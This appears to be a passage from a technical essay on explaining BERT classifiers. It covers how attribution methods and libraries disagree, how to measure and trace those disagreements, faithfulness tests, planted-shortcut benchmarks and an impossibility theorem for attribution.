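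The random baseline's published scores are 0.258 for sentiment, 0.387 for grammar and 0.293 for hate speech, so random highlighting appears to beat every established method on grammar. The grammar and hate speech scores have probably been swapped. Random highlighting should have a precision close to the share of words that people marked, and the precision of 0.178 in the same row of results fits the grammar task. Combined with the recall of 0.830 in that row, it gives a score of 0.293. If the scores were swapped, random highlighting scored 0.387 on hate speech, above rollout, AttCAT and integrated gradients, though it may have highlighted more words than they did.

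All of these tests measure plausibility, which is agreement with annotators. Mihaila chose it deliberately, arguing that faithfulness tests produce unnatural texts by removing words, and that a network can compensate for the missing words. Those are real difficulties, but measuring plausibility doesn't solve them, because it doesn't test which words the classifier used.

With only the twelve weights from each token to [CLS], ExpNet scored 0.503 on hate speech, better than its full version. In the last layer, those weights affect only the new vector at the token's own position. The classification head ignores that vector, so changing the weights could not change the label. The weights may still be useful clues to what people would mark, because BERT computes them from vectors that also feed [CLS].

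The name "charles" influenced a question classifier that Sundararajan and colleagues examined. Annotators would also have no reason to mark that name, so an explanation that showed the model's reliance on it would lose points on a test like ExpNet's.

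## How much explanations of the same prediction disagree

Attention rollout, integrated gradients and LIME can explain the same prediction differently, and several research groups have measured by how much. Most of their figures compare different methods. But someone who compares Captum with transformers-interpret is usually comparing two set-ups of the same method, and there is much less evidence about that. The size of a disagreement also depends on how one measures it.

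### Rank, top tokens and sign

Suppose that two libraries score the words of "a dull but lovely film" for the label "positive":

| Token | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| dull | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| but | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| lovely | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| film | 0.20 | −0.05 |

Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, takes every pair of tokens and checks whether both libraries put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both lists and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

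$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five words make ten pairs. The libraries order two of those pairs differently, "film" and "but", and "film" and "a", so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

A second measure is the overlap between the libraries' $k$ highest-scoring tokens. With $k = 2$, Library A selects "lovely" and "film" while Library B selects "lovely" and "but", so they share one of the two tokens. If the libraries rank by magnitude and ignore the sign, both select "lovely" and "dull", and the overlap is complete.

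The third measure is the share of tokens with the same sign, which is four out of five here. The three measures have different chance levels. Random rankings of five tokens have an average tau of 0 and an average top-two overlap of 40 percent. Random signs match half the time if positive and negative are equally common, so the 80 percent sign agreement here is only 30 percentage points above chance.

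Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use a variant of top-$k$ overlap called agreement@k. It takes all the tokens that at least one method selected and averages the share of methods that selected each. For two methods that select $k$ tokens each and have $o$ in common, this gives

$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{k}{2k - o}$$

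Two methods with no selected tokens in common score 0.5, not 0. With the signed scores above, the result is 2/3.

[CLS] and [SEP] can change all of these figures without any change in the word scores. Suppose that Library A keeps both tokens in its baseline, so they score zero. Library B might do the same, or it might replace them and give them scores of 0.60 and 0.15:

| Measure | Words only | Special tokens at zero in both | Special tokens at zero in A only |
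|---|---|---|---|
| Tau, signed scores | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Tau, magnitudes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Top-two overlap, magnitudes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Same sign (or both zero) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

These tau values use the standard correction for ties. In the middle column, the special tokens come last by magnitude in both lists, which adds ten pairs on which the libraries agree by construction. In the last column, [CLS] is at the top of one list and the bottom of the other. A real change of baseline would also change the word scores, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

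The effect on tau shrinks in longer texts. Pairs that include a special token make up 11 of the 21 pairs here, but only about 4 percent of the pairs in a 100-word text. The effect on top-$k$ overlap doesn't shrink in this way, because [CLS] can take one of the $k$ places in a text of any length.

### Different methods on the same model

Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared methods on tables, images and text, and found considerable disagreement on all three, according to *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022). Krishna and colleagues also reported that the disagreement constantly frustrated people who use these methods at work. For text, they compared the top 11 tokens, a quarter of the average sentence length.

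Neely and colleagues' own study is closer to the BERT case. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, on two datasets of film reviews and three of sentence pairs. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test texts per model. They used Captum for every attribution method except attention, with padding as the baseline where a method needed one.

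Besides integrated gradients and LIME, they tested DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network on the real input with its activity on a baseline. They also included two versions of SHAP, Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives the average tau for some of the pairs:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT, short reviews | DistilBERT, long reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs (MNLI) | LSTM, short reviews |
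|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The attention scores use rollout for DistilBERT and plain attention weights for the LSTM. A tau of 0.50 means two methods order 75 percent of token pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.05 means about 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On DistilBERT, only methods with a shared design agree even moderately. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both aim to approximate SHAP values, yet their rankings are almost unrelated.

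Agreement also varied widely around these averages. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on short reviews, the standard deviation between texts was 0.19. Random rankings of 20 tokens would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so on many individual reviews the two methods agreed about as little as random rankings would.

Neely and colleagues rank "all input tokens" but don't say whether these include [CLS] and [SEP]. Including them would matter most for the short reviews, where pairs containing either token would make up a larger share of all pairs.

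It helps to compare the disagreement between methods with how much one method's scores change when the model is retrained. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets, from different random initialisations, and correlated the scores that each of four methods gave for the two models. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, with the lowest for a method that traces attention weights through the layers.

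These are Pearson correlations, which are calculated from the scores rather than their ranks, so they aren't directly comparable to tau. If the scores were normally distributed, these correlations would correspond to a tau of roughly 0.52 to 0.73. Attribution scores are often skewed, and the studies use different methods and data, but the comparison still suggests that changing the method can alter an explanation more than retraining the model does.

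### Choosing how many tokens to compare

Low rank correlation might exaggerate the disagreement for someone who only looks at the words with the strongest attributions. Neely and colleagues show a short review in which nearly every method highlights "technically", though the average tau between the methods is 0.01. The methods differ mostly in how they rank words that a reader would probably ignore.

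In 2023, Kamp and colleagues compared only the tokens that each method ranked highest. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained 9,824 test examples with six methods. LIME and Partition SHAP, which both run the model on altered texts, agreed most. Pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient times input agreed least. Krishna and colleagues had found the opposite, that gradient methods agreed more than methods that alter the text.

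The choice of $k$ affects these results. For most pairs, agreement rose with $k$, which must happen eventually because two methods that select every token agree perfectly. The same $k$ also covers a larger share of a short sentence than of a long one. Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing $k$ separately for each text and method by counting peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and the text's average. This gave averages of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, compared with about 4 that people marked. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, agreement improved by at most 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4.

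*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) reports clear cases where attribution methods select different neighbouring words in the same phrase. In 1,951 two-word phrases made of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", the plain gradient selected the noun. Gradient times input selected the determiner in 899 of them. A display of single words would show these as disagreements, although both methods point to the same phrase.

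Counting phrases instead of tokens raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69. The paper compares these figures with chance levels of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. Phrases look much better in this comparison, but the chance levels assume four selected tokens per text, while the agreement figures use the peak-counting rule, which usually selects more.

Their paper also includes a fairer baseline, made by shuffling each method's scores within a text and applying the same rule. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Actual agreement is only about 0.03 higher in both cases, so most of the apparent gain from using phrases seems to arise because phrases are easier to match by chance. Counting only positive scores when setting the threshold worked better, and every method then agreed more with the others than with its own shuffled scores.

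Explanations usually agree more easily on sign. Kamp and colleagues cite a study of software-defect prediction by Roy and colleagues (2022), who found the most disagreement about the top features, less about rank and the least about sign. This order arises partly because some measures show more agreement by chance than others, so it doesn't mean that signs are especially reliable.

### Whether agreement is evidence of quality

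Some researchers have used agreement as a test of explanations. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights were not explanations, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving out each word. Others then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention-based explanations.

Neely and colleagues reject this kind of test. If integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME don't agree with each other on DistilBERT, none of them can serve as the standard for judging attention. Without an independent standard, a correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. A single ranking may also be too narrow to capture how a model works, so several different rankings could all be faithful. For example, when two words contradict each other across a pair of sentences, it isn't clear that either should rank first.

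They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. This proposal is weaker than their criticism because, like the ExpNet comparison, it tests plausibility.

Kamp and colleagues (2024) cautiously defend agreement between methods as indirect evidence of faithfulness. They compare it to reproducibility in science, where a finding is more credible if people reach it by different means. They argue that if one method disagrees with most of the others, the majority is more likely to be right. This works only if the methods truly differ, they add, because methods with similar designs may agree for that reason alone.

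That condition is hard to meet. In Neely and colleagues' results for DistilBERT, the highest correlations are between methods where one builds on the other. Shared settings can also force methods to agree on part of the result. For example, two methods that both keep [CLS] in the baseline will both give it a score of zero. A majority is therefore informative only after one has checked what its methods have in common.

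In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (December 2025) tried to test whether outliers are more often wrong. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on artificial texts with random labels. Each text had 20 tokens, such as a random sequence of commas and full stops. Since there was nothing to learn, no position or token type should have mattered more than another on average. They trained each model ten times on each of three datasets. After removing [CLS] and [SEP] from the scores, they recorded which token each of six methods ranked first.

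Some methods were strongly biased anyway. On ModernBERT with commas and full stops, the plain gradient usually chose a token near the start. Its choices were 0.66 away from an even spread over positions, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choices of position differed most from those of the other methods was also the furthest from an even spread. The same was true for types of token in four of the six.

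The result supports the majority argument, but less strongly than it might seem from the count. If most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it must also be far from most of the others, so the two measures must often match. Also, a network trained on random labels may actually respond more to its first token, in which case a method that points to that token is correct. The methods disagreed about the same networks, so they can't all have been correct, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones were wrong.

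Kamp and colleagues also tested BERT and ModernBERT on real sentences, and both models could tell causal statements from others almost perfectly. Each text joined three sentences, and the test set included all six orders of each trio, so the strongest sentence came first, second and third equally often. On BERT, the methods favored the last sentence slightly too often. For causal texts, the method that differed most from the others was again the most biased on both models. ModernBERT was less biased than BERT about position in most of the artificial tests but more biased about types of token, so using a newer model doesn't by itself remove the bias.

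### Methods that measure different effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most disagreement comes from methods answering different questions, largely because of their baselines. One of their examples is a network trained on data from the formula

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. Consider a case with $X_1 = 1.5$ and $X_2 = 2$. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, the scores are:

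| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1.5 | 2 | $X_2$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of average values | 1.5 | 0 | $X_1$ |

Every row is correct. The gradient measures how quickly the output would change. The second row measures each variable's contribution compared with zero, and the third compared with a typical case. A rank correlation would count the reversal between the last two rows as disagreement.

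Koenen and Wright also used a measure that such shifts don't affect: the correlation between a variable's scores and its known effects across 1,000 test cases. Subtracting 2 from every score of $X_2$ leaves this correlation unchanged. In simulations with 200 networks per setting, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, both with average values as the baseline, and the SHAP methods all tracked the true effects closely. Plain gradients did badly on this test but were among the best at separating variables that mattered from those that didn't.

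The argument works well for tables of numbers in which each variable adds its own effect. Koenen and Wright simulated only such data, with no interactions between variables and no text, and used networks without attention. In BERT, as noted for [PAD] and [UNK], a new baseline can do more than shift the scores. Texts also have no fixed columns, since the third word may be "lovely" in one review and "the" in another, so there is no obvious way to follow one variable across 1,000 cases.

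Neely and colleagues found that on short reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the LSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT. Different baselines can't explain the low agreement on DistilBERT either, because both methods used padding as the baseline and are meant to divide up the same change in output. One possible reason is that DistilBERT's attention multiplies values from different tokens, and the two methods can split the credit for a product differently. Another is that the DeepLIFT scores for DistilBERT were wrong, since DeepLIFT is easy to run incorrectly on a network with unusual parts.

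### Different implementations of the same method

There appears to be no published controlled comparison of Captum and transformers-interpret on the same predictions. The nearest evidence is *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a library that explains models of DNA. In it, the library's developer compares tangermeme's version of DeepLIFT/SHAP (which Neely and colleagues call Deep-SHAP) with Captum's.

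The method uses ordinary gradients except at non-linear operations, where it replaces the gradient with the change in the operation's output divided by the change in its input, measured between the reference and the real sequence. This avoids the flat-spot defect of plain gradients. Both libraries identify non-linear operations by looking them up in a list. If a non-linear operation is missing from the list, they use its ordinary gradient, and the scores are usually wrong.

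The test model predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. It outputs a total count and a profile over 1,000 positions. The developer inserted a known binding pattern into a random sequence of 2,114 DNA letters and gave both libraries the same 20 shuffled sequences as references.

The two libraries gave identical scores for the count once their outputs were processed the same way. By default, tangermeme multiplies the scores by the observed sequence and Captum doesn't, so comparing the default outputs would have shown a difference caused only by that multiplication.

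Captum's convergence deltas for the count were also misleading. They ranged from about −2.3 to −3.8, which would normally mean that the scores were badly wrong. But Captum calculated them after applying a standard correction for DNA data that the developer had added, and the corrected scores didn't have to add up to the change in output. Without the correction, the deltas were below a millionth.

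The profile output revealed a real error. Reducing the profile to a single number required an extra layer that was on neither library's list, and the deltas in tangermeme rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. Tangermeme printed a warning, but Captum did not. Comparing the two libraries' plotted scores would not have revealed the problem, because they looked the same. After the developer added the layer to both lists, the deltas fell to nearly zero and the scores still matched.

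The error could change the conclusion. In a sequence with a weaker version of the binding pattern, the faulty scores highlighted the pattern, but the corrected scores did not. The model's predicted profile for that sequence showed no clear sign of binding either.

This comparison covers one model and a handful of sequences, and the person who chose the examples wrote one of the two libraries. Some of the findings should still apply to text. Two separately written programs can match when they use the same references, output and treatment of each layer, so different settings are a more likely cause of disagreement than a deep difference between libraries. Two programs can also make the same mistake, so matching scores don't prove that either is correct.

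The missing-layer problem doesn't affect integrated gradients, which uses ordinary gradients throughout. It may affect the DeepLIFT figures for DistilBERT, because Neely and colleagues used Captum's version and the attention mechanism contains several non-linear operations. They don't report convergence deltas, which would help show whether this happened. The DNA comparison also doesn't test a case where one program calls the other, as transformers-interpret does with Captum. In that case, an error in Captum's calculation would appear in both.

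### Why these figures don't measure the effect of settings

The disagreement between integrated gradients and LIME says nothing about how much the scores would change if a user replaced [PAD] with [UNK]. Single settings can produce almost any level of agreement, as three cases from earlier in the discussion show:

| Setting changed | Tau | Same top token by magnitude | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
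| Rescaling the list to unit length | 1 | yes | all |
| Explaining the other class's probability, with two classes | −1 | yes | none |
| Length instead of sum, for "love", "but" and "dull" | 0.33 | no | 1 of 3 |

The second row would look like the worst possible disagreement, even though the two lists contain the same information. In the first row, the printed numbers might differ by a factor of ten while every measure in the table shows perfect agreement.

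Some comparisons between methods also include differences in settings that are not clear from the methods' names. The 2023 and 2024 studies by Kamp and colleagues count "Integrated Gradient" and "Integrated Gradient × Input" as two methods. The first seems to be the averaged gradient alone, which Captum returns when a user turns off `multiply_by_inputs`, and the second is closer to the usual formula. In the 2024 study, the agreement between "Integrated Gradient" and every other method, including the multiplied version, was at most 0.59, and its agreement with its own shuffled scores was 0.60. Changing one option in the same software was apparently enough to reduce agreement on the top tokens to chance.

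The plain gradient in that study probably also differs from the other gradient methods in how the software turned each token's vector into a score. It selected exactly the same number of tokens when Kamp and colleagues ignored negative scores, so it evidently had none. We would expect this if the software used the length of each token's gradient, which can't be negative. The other gradient methods had negative scores, so they must have kept the signs. Some of the apparent disagreement between methods may therefore come from this difference in scoring.

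There is a similar doubt about the tau of about 0.5 between Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients. Grad-SHAP estimates its scores from random samples, so two runs on the same text may not agree perfectly either. Neely and colleagues don't report how well a method agrees with a second run of itself on the same model, so we can't separate sampling noise from a real difference between the methods.

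## Tracing a disagreement and testing what remains

When two scripts give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, the most reliable way to find the setting that differs is to compare their calculations in the order they run, fixing each difference before going on. The final scores are the worst place to start, because an extra token or a wrong position number changes everything computed after it.

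### Nine comparisons

| What to compare | What a difference means |
|---|---|
| 1. Token IDs, including special tokens | The scripts explain different texts. The tokenizer, lowercasing or maximum length differs. |
| 2. All the logits, to several decimal places | The weights, positions, segments or mask differ, or one script left dropout on. |
| 3. The explained number, $F(x)$ | One script explains another class, or a probability instead of a logit. |
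| 4. The baseline at every position, and its output $F(x')$ | The scores measure different changes. [CLS] and [SEP] are the first positions to check. |
| 5. The layer, and whether the script scores its input or output | The paths differ, even if the totals agree. |
| 6. Positions, segments and mask along the path | The scripts hold different inputs fixed. |
| 7. Integration rule and number of points | If the gap shrinks with more points, it was approximation error. |
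| 8. Each token's 768 raw attributions, then its single score | If only the single scores differ, one script sums and the other uses a mean or length. |
| 9. Scores before and after rescaling and merging | If one list is a constant multiple of the other, only the scale differs. |

The third comparison needs care when a script explains several texts at once. According to Captum's *FAQ*, a single integer as the target selects that class for every text in the batch. In contrast, transformers-interpret selects each text's predicted class, so the two scripts would agree on some texts and disagree on others.

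Because transformers-interpret uses Captum for the calculation, a few lines of Python can help find why the two disagree. The code wraps Captum's `attribute` function so that it prints its arguments and saves its raw result. If the raw results from both scripts match, the cause must be in comparison 8 or 9. If the arguments match but the raw results don't, the scripts probably set Captum up with different models, output functions or layers, or use different Captum versions.

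The sums of the raw scores also help locate the cause. Totals of 3.2 and 0.66 suggest that one script explains a logit and the other a probability. If both totals are 3.2 but "love" scores 1.9 in one script and 1.4 in the other, the layer is a more likely cause. Equal totals don't rule out the baseline, though, because in the toy model with output $c \times w$, two baselines gave the same total but divided it differently.

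Suppose a Captum script attributes the "positive" logit of a BERT classifier to the whole embedding layer, using Captum's default baseline. The user can change one setting at a time to match transformers-interpret and check that each change has the expected effect. Keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline should make their scores exactly zero. Replacing the logit with the softmax probability should bring the total between −1 and 1. Switching to the word embeddings should change individual scores but not the total, provided the positions and segments stay fixed. Dividing the scores by their Euclidean norm should make their squares add up to 1.

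Once everything matches, two correct implementations of integrated gradients should agree up to numerical error. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, and a different graphics card or batch size can change the last few. Many 16-bit calculations keep only about three, so both scripts should use the same precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, a remaining gap of 0.05 at "love" is far too large to come from rounding, so either a setting still differs or one program has a bug.

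### The 2026 protocol and checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the July 2026 taxonomy, proposes a shorter protocol for disagreements. Users first check that both methods explain the same output at the same level (tokens or words, for instance), then compare how each represents missing inputs, including the baseline. Next, they measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. They should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches.

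This protocol suits comparisons between different methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, which can still differ when their shared settings match. Two scripts that both run integrated gradients should show no substantive difference once their settings match. For the BERT case, the protocol also lacks a necessary first step, which is checking that both programs got the same prediction from the model. Without that check, the RoBERTa position fault in transformers-interpret would go unnoticed.

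The taxonomy's ten-item reporting checklist is more thorough. With settings like those that transformers-interpret probably uses, a user could fill it in like this:

| Item | Entry for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Fine-tuned DistilBERT, probability of "positive" |
| Features and display | Word pieces, signed sums, list scaled to unit length |
| Baseline | [PAD] for each text token, [CLS] and [SEP] kept |
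| Meaning of a missing input | Replacement by that one baseline |
| Path | Straight line through the word embeddings, 50 points |
| Axioms | Completeness holds before rescaling, not after |
| Approximation | Convergence delta for each text, no random sampling |
| Sanity check | Change in the scores after randomising the weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | One test of each, with results |
| Known weaknesses | Vectors on the path match no real word |

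The taxonomy presents the checklist as a proposal, not an adopted standard. The checklist doesn't explicitly list software versions, position numbers or the attention mask, so a BERT report should add them.

The sanity check in the table comes from Adebayo and colleagues. Replacing a network's learned weights with random ones should change an explanation of what the network learned. The forced scores for [CLS] fail this check because [CLS] gets zero when the baseline keeps it and the whole total after the last layer, whatever the weights are. These scores therefore can't be evidence about what fine-tuning taught the model.

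### Removing words and keeping words

Two scripts with matching settings will agree, but they may share a mistake. Even correct integrated gradients scores may be high for words whose removal hardly affects the label. Testing faithfulness requires changing the text and running the classifier again.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, popularised two such tests. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation ranks highest, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $p_k$ the probability of the predicted class. Then

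$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_k(x) - p_k(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_k(x) - p_k(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after removing the chosen words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words, so a low value is good. Suppose that a classifier gives "I love you, I like you" a "positive" probability of 0.95, and that two libraries each choose two words:

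| Chosen words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love, like | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| love, you (first) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first pair does better on both tests. The second pair looks poor mainly on comprehensiveness, because "like" remains in the text and keeps the probability high.

Papers don't always use the names the same way. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses sufficiency so that higher is better, and the December 2025 study by Kamp and colleagues describes the two tests the other way round. Anyone comparing published figures should check each paper's formula.

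The number of chosen words also matters. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing attention layers affects explanations, uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over many cut-offs and scores labels instead of probabilities. An explanation gets one point if removing its top words changes the label, and another if keeping only those words preserves it. In the example, "love" and "like" would get both points, while "love" and the first "you" would get only the second. This score ignores a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55, but many users want to know whether the label changes. The study also makes each type of explanation select the same number of tokens, so that single words and longer spans can be compared fairly.

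*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a similar problem for tests that use the whole list of scores, where a method could do well just because its scores led the test to keep more of the text. Its tests perturb the input at random, guided by the scores, but control how much of it remains. They repeat this at 19 levels from 5 to 95 percent, with 15 random samples at each, and summarise the results by the area under a curve. The experiments use Llama and Mistral, which read from left to right, so they don't show which method is best for BERT.

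*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* tried several kinds of model, including RoBERTa, and found that words people mark as evidence don't necessarily score well on these tests. A classifier may rely on other words, or respond strangely to a text containing only the marked ones.

### The objection from unusual inputs

Removing "love" and "like" leaves "I you, I you", which BERT rarely saw in training. If the probability then falls, the cause could be the missing words or the odd text.

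*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes a hypothetical BERT classifier fine-tuned on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with [MASK] creates an input unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. The prediction for that input may depend on the network's starting weights rather than on anything it learned about sentiment, yet every word's score depends on that prediction. The paper argues that this violates readers' reasonable expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from its data.

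One response is to remove the top-ranked words from all the training texts and train a new model on what remains, so that the gaps are familiar to it. If the ranking was good, this model should do much worse than one trained after random removals. But this requires a full training run for each method and cut-off. It also tests a different model, which may have learned to use "like" when "love" was missing, something the original classifier might never have done.

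Another response is to train the model in advance on the kinds of changes the test will make. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes, such as replacing a token with a mask, and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of those changes within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on such changes. If the score for "love" predicts a fall of 0.15 and the observed fall is 0.12, the explanation passes at a tolerance of 0.05. For BERT, the training condition would mean fine-tuning with some words randomly masked. The definition makes clear what a test shows, but most existing classifiers don't meet the training condition.

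For an existing classifier, it is easier to repeat the test with several fillers, as suggested earlier for comparing baselines. Using more than one kind of test also helps, because *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that popular faithfulness tests often rank the same methods differently.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

If researchers know which words a classifier uses, they can check explanations without removing anything. To arrange this, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest case, a text with the token "#0" always had label 0 and one with "#1" always had label 1.

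Two harder shortcuts used a pair of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if another special token was present. In the other, "#0" and "#1" both appeared and their order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues ran nine tests by planting all three shortcuts in each of three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity). The altered texts made each dataset 20 percent larger.

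They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts containing the planted tokens, the BERT models were right at least 99.7 percent of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, so no other words in them predicted the label. The BERT models' accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

A good explanation should rank the planted tokens first. The table gives precision, the share of top places that went to planted tokens. With a single planted token, only the top place counts. The last column is the average of the published figures for all nine tests:

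| Method on BERT | Short reviews, one token | Long reviews, one token | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LIME with [UNK], 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, [MASK], 1,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, zero vectors | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
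| Gradient of the logit, mean of the components | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, logit, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, probability, [PAD] | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

How each method was set up mattered as much as which method was chosen. Changing how the gradient was reduced to one number raised its average from 0.42 to 0.98. For integrated gradients, switching the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] raised the average from 0.36 to 0.65 when explaining logits. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, except for some gains with the [MASK] baseline when explaining probabilities.

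The bottom row is the closest to what transformers-interpret appears to do, which is a reason not to rely on the package's default settings to find shortcuts. But the match isn't exact. Bastings and colleagues left the start and end markers unchanged for LIME, but they don't mention doing so for integrated gradients. If their [PAD] baseline replaced [CLS], that token could have ranked first in many texts and counted as a miss. Rerunning the test with [CLS] kept in the baseline would show how much this lowered precision.

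LayerNorm may explain two of the other poor results. Apart from a tiny constant, it gives the same output if one adds a number $c$ to every component of its input $u$, or multiplies them all by a positive number $a$. The gradient before LayerNorm must therefore satisfy

$$\mathrm{LN}(u + c) = \mathrm{LN}(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_d \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_d} = 0, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(a u) = \mathrm{LN}(u) \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_d u_d\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_d} = 0$$

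The left-hand sum is 768 times the mean of the gradient, and the right-hand sum is gradient times input. If Bastings and colleagues took the gradient at this point, both methods would give every token a score of zero in exact arithmetic, and the rankings would come from rounding errors. The planted token has the largest gradient, so it would tend to have the largest rounding error, which could be positive or negative. That would rank it first in about half of the texts, which is roughly what the table shows.

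Integrated gradients from zero vectors would fail for the same reason, because the layer above would receive the same vectors at every point on the path except the zero baseline itself. This fits the published results, in which integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, for both logits and probabilities, at both 100 and 1,000 steps. The explanation is an inference, but the convergence delta could test it. If the explanation is correct, the delta would be about as large as the whole change in output. A baseline of zeros is therefore a poor choice when scoring the input of LayerNorm in Captum.

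Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple shortcuts in BERT. It needs no baseline and only one gradient calculation, but it has no sign because it is a length. The recommendation doesn't extend to other networks. On an LSTM, gradient length found the single planted token in toxic comments only 37 percent of the time, while integrated gradients, computed on the logit with a baseline of zero vectors, always found it.

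The results come from one trained copy of each model and one run, on English texts with two labels. Real shortcuts also use ordinary words and work only most of the time. For example, BERT models trained on film reviews have learned to rely on ratings such as "7 / 10" in the text. Finding a token that always determines the label is probably easier, so a method that fails at that deserves little trust for this purpose.

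### What the impossibility theorem covers

Better settings can't remove every limit. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can't answer some questions about a model. Completeness has its usual meaning, with an average over baselines if there are several. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the method's scores are the scores for those functions put together.

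Suppose that a user sees the scores and wants to know how the model behaves near the real input, for instance whether a small increase in one input would raise or lower the output. The user applies some rule to the scores to decide. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of saying "raise" among all the models where that is right, and specificity its lowest chance of saying "lower" among all the models where that is right. Under the theorem's assumptions, every rule satisfies

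$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already reaches 1.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave differently near the input and offset the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must extend outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, so that the difference can cancel.

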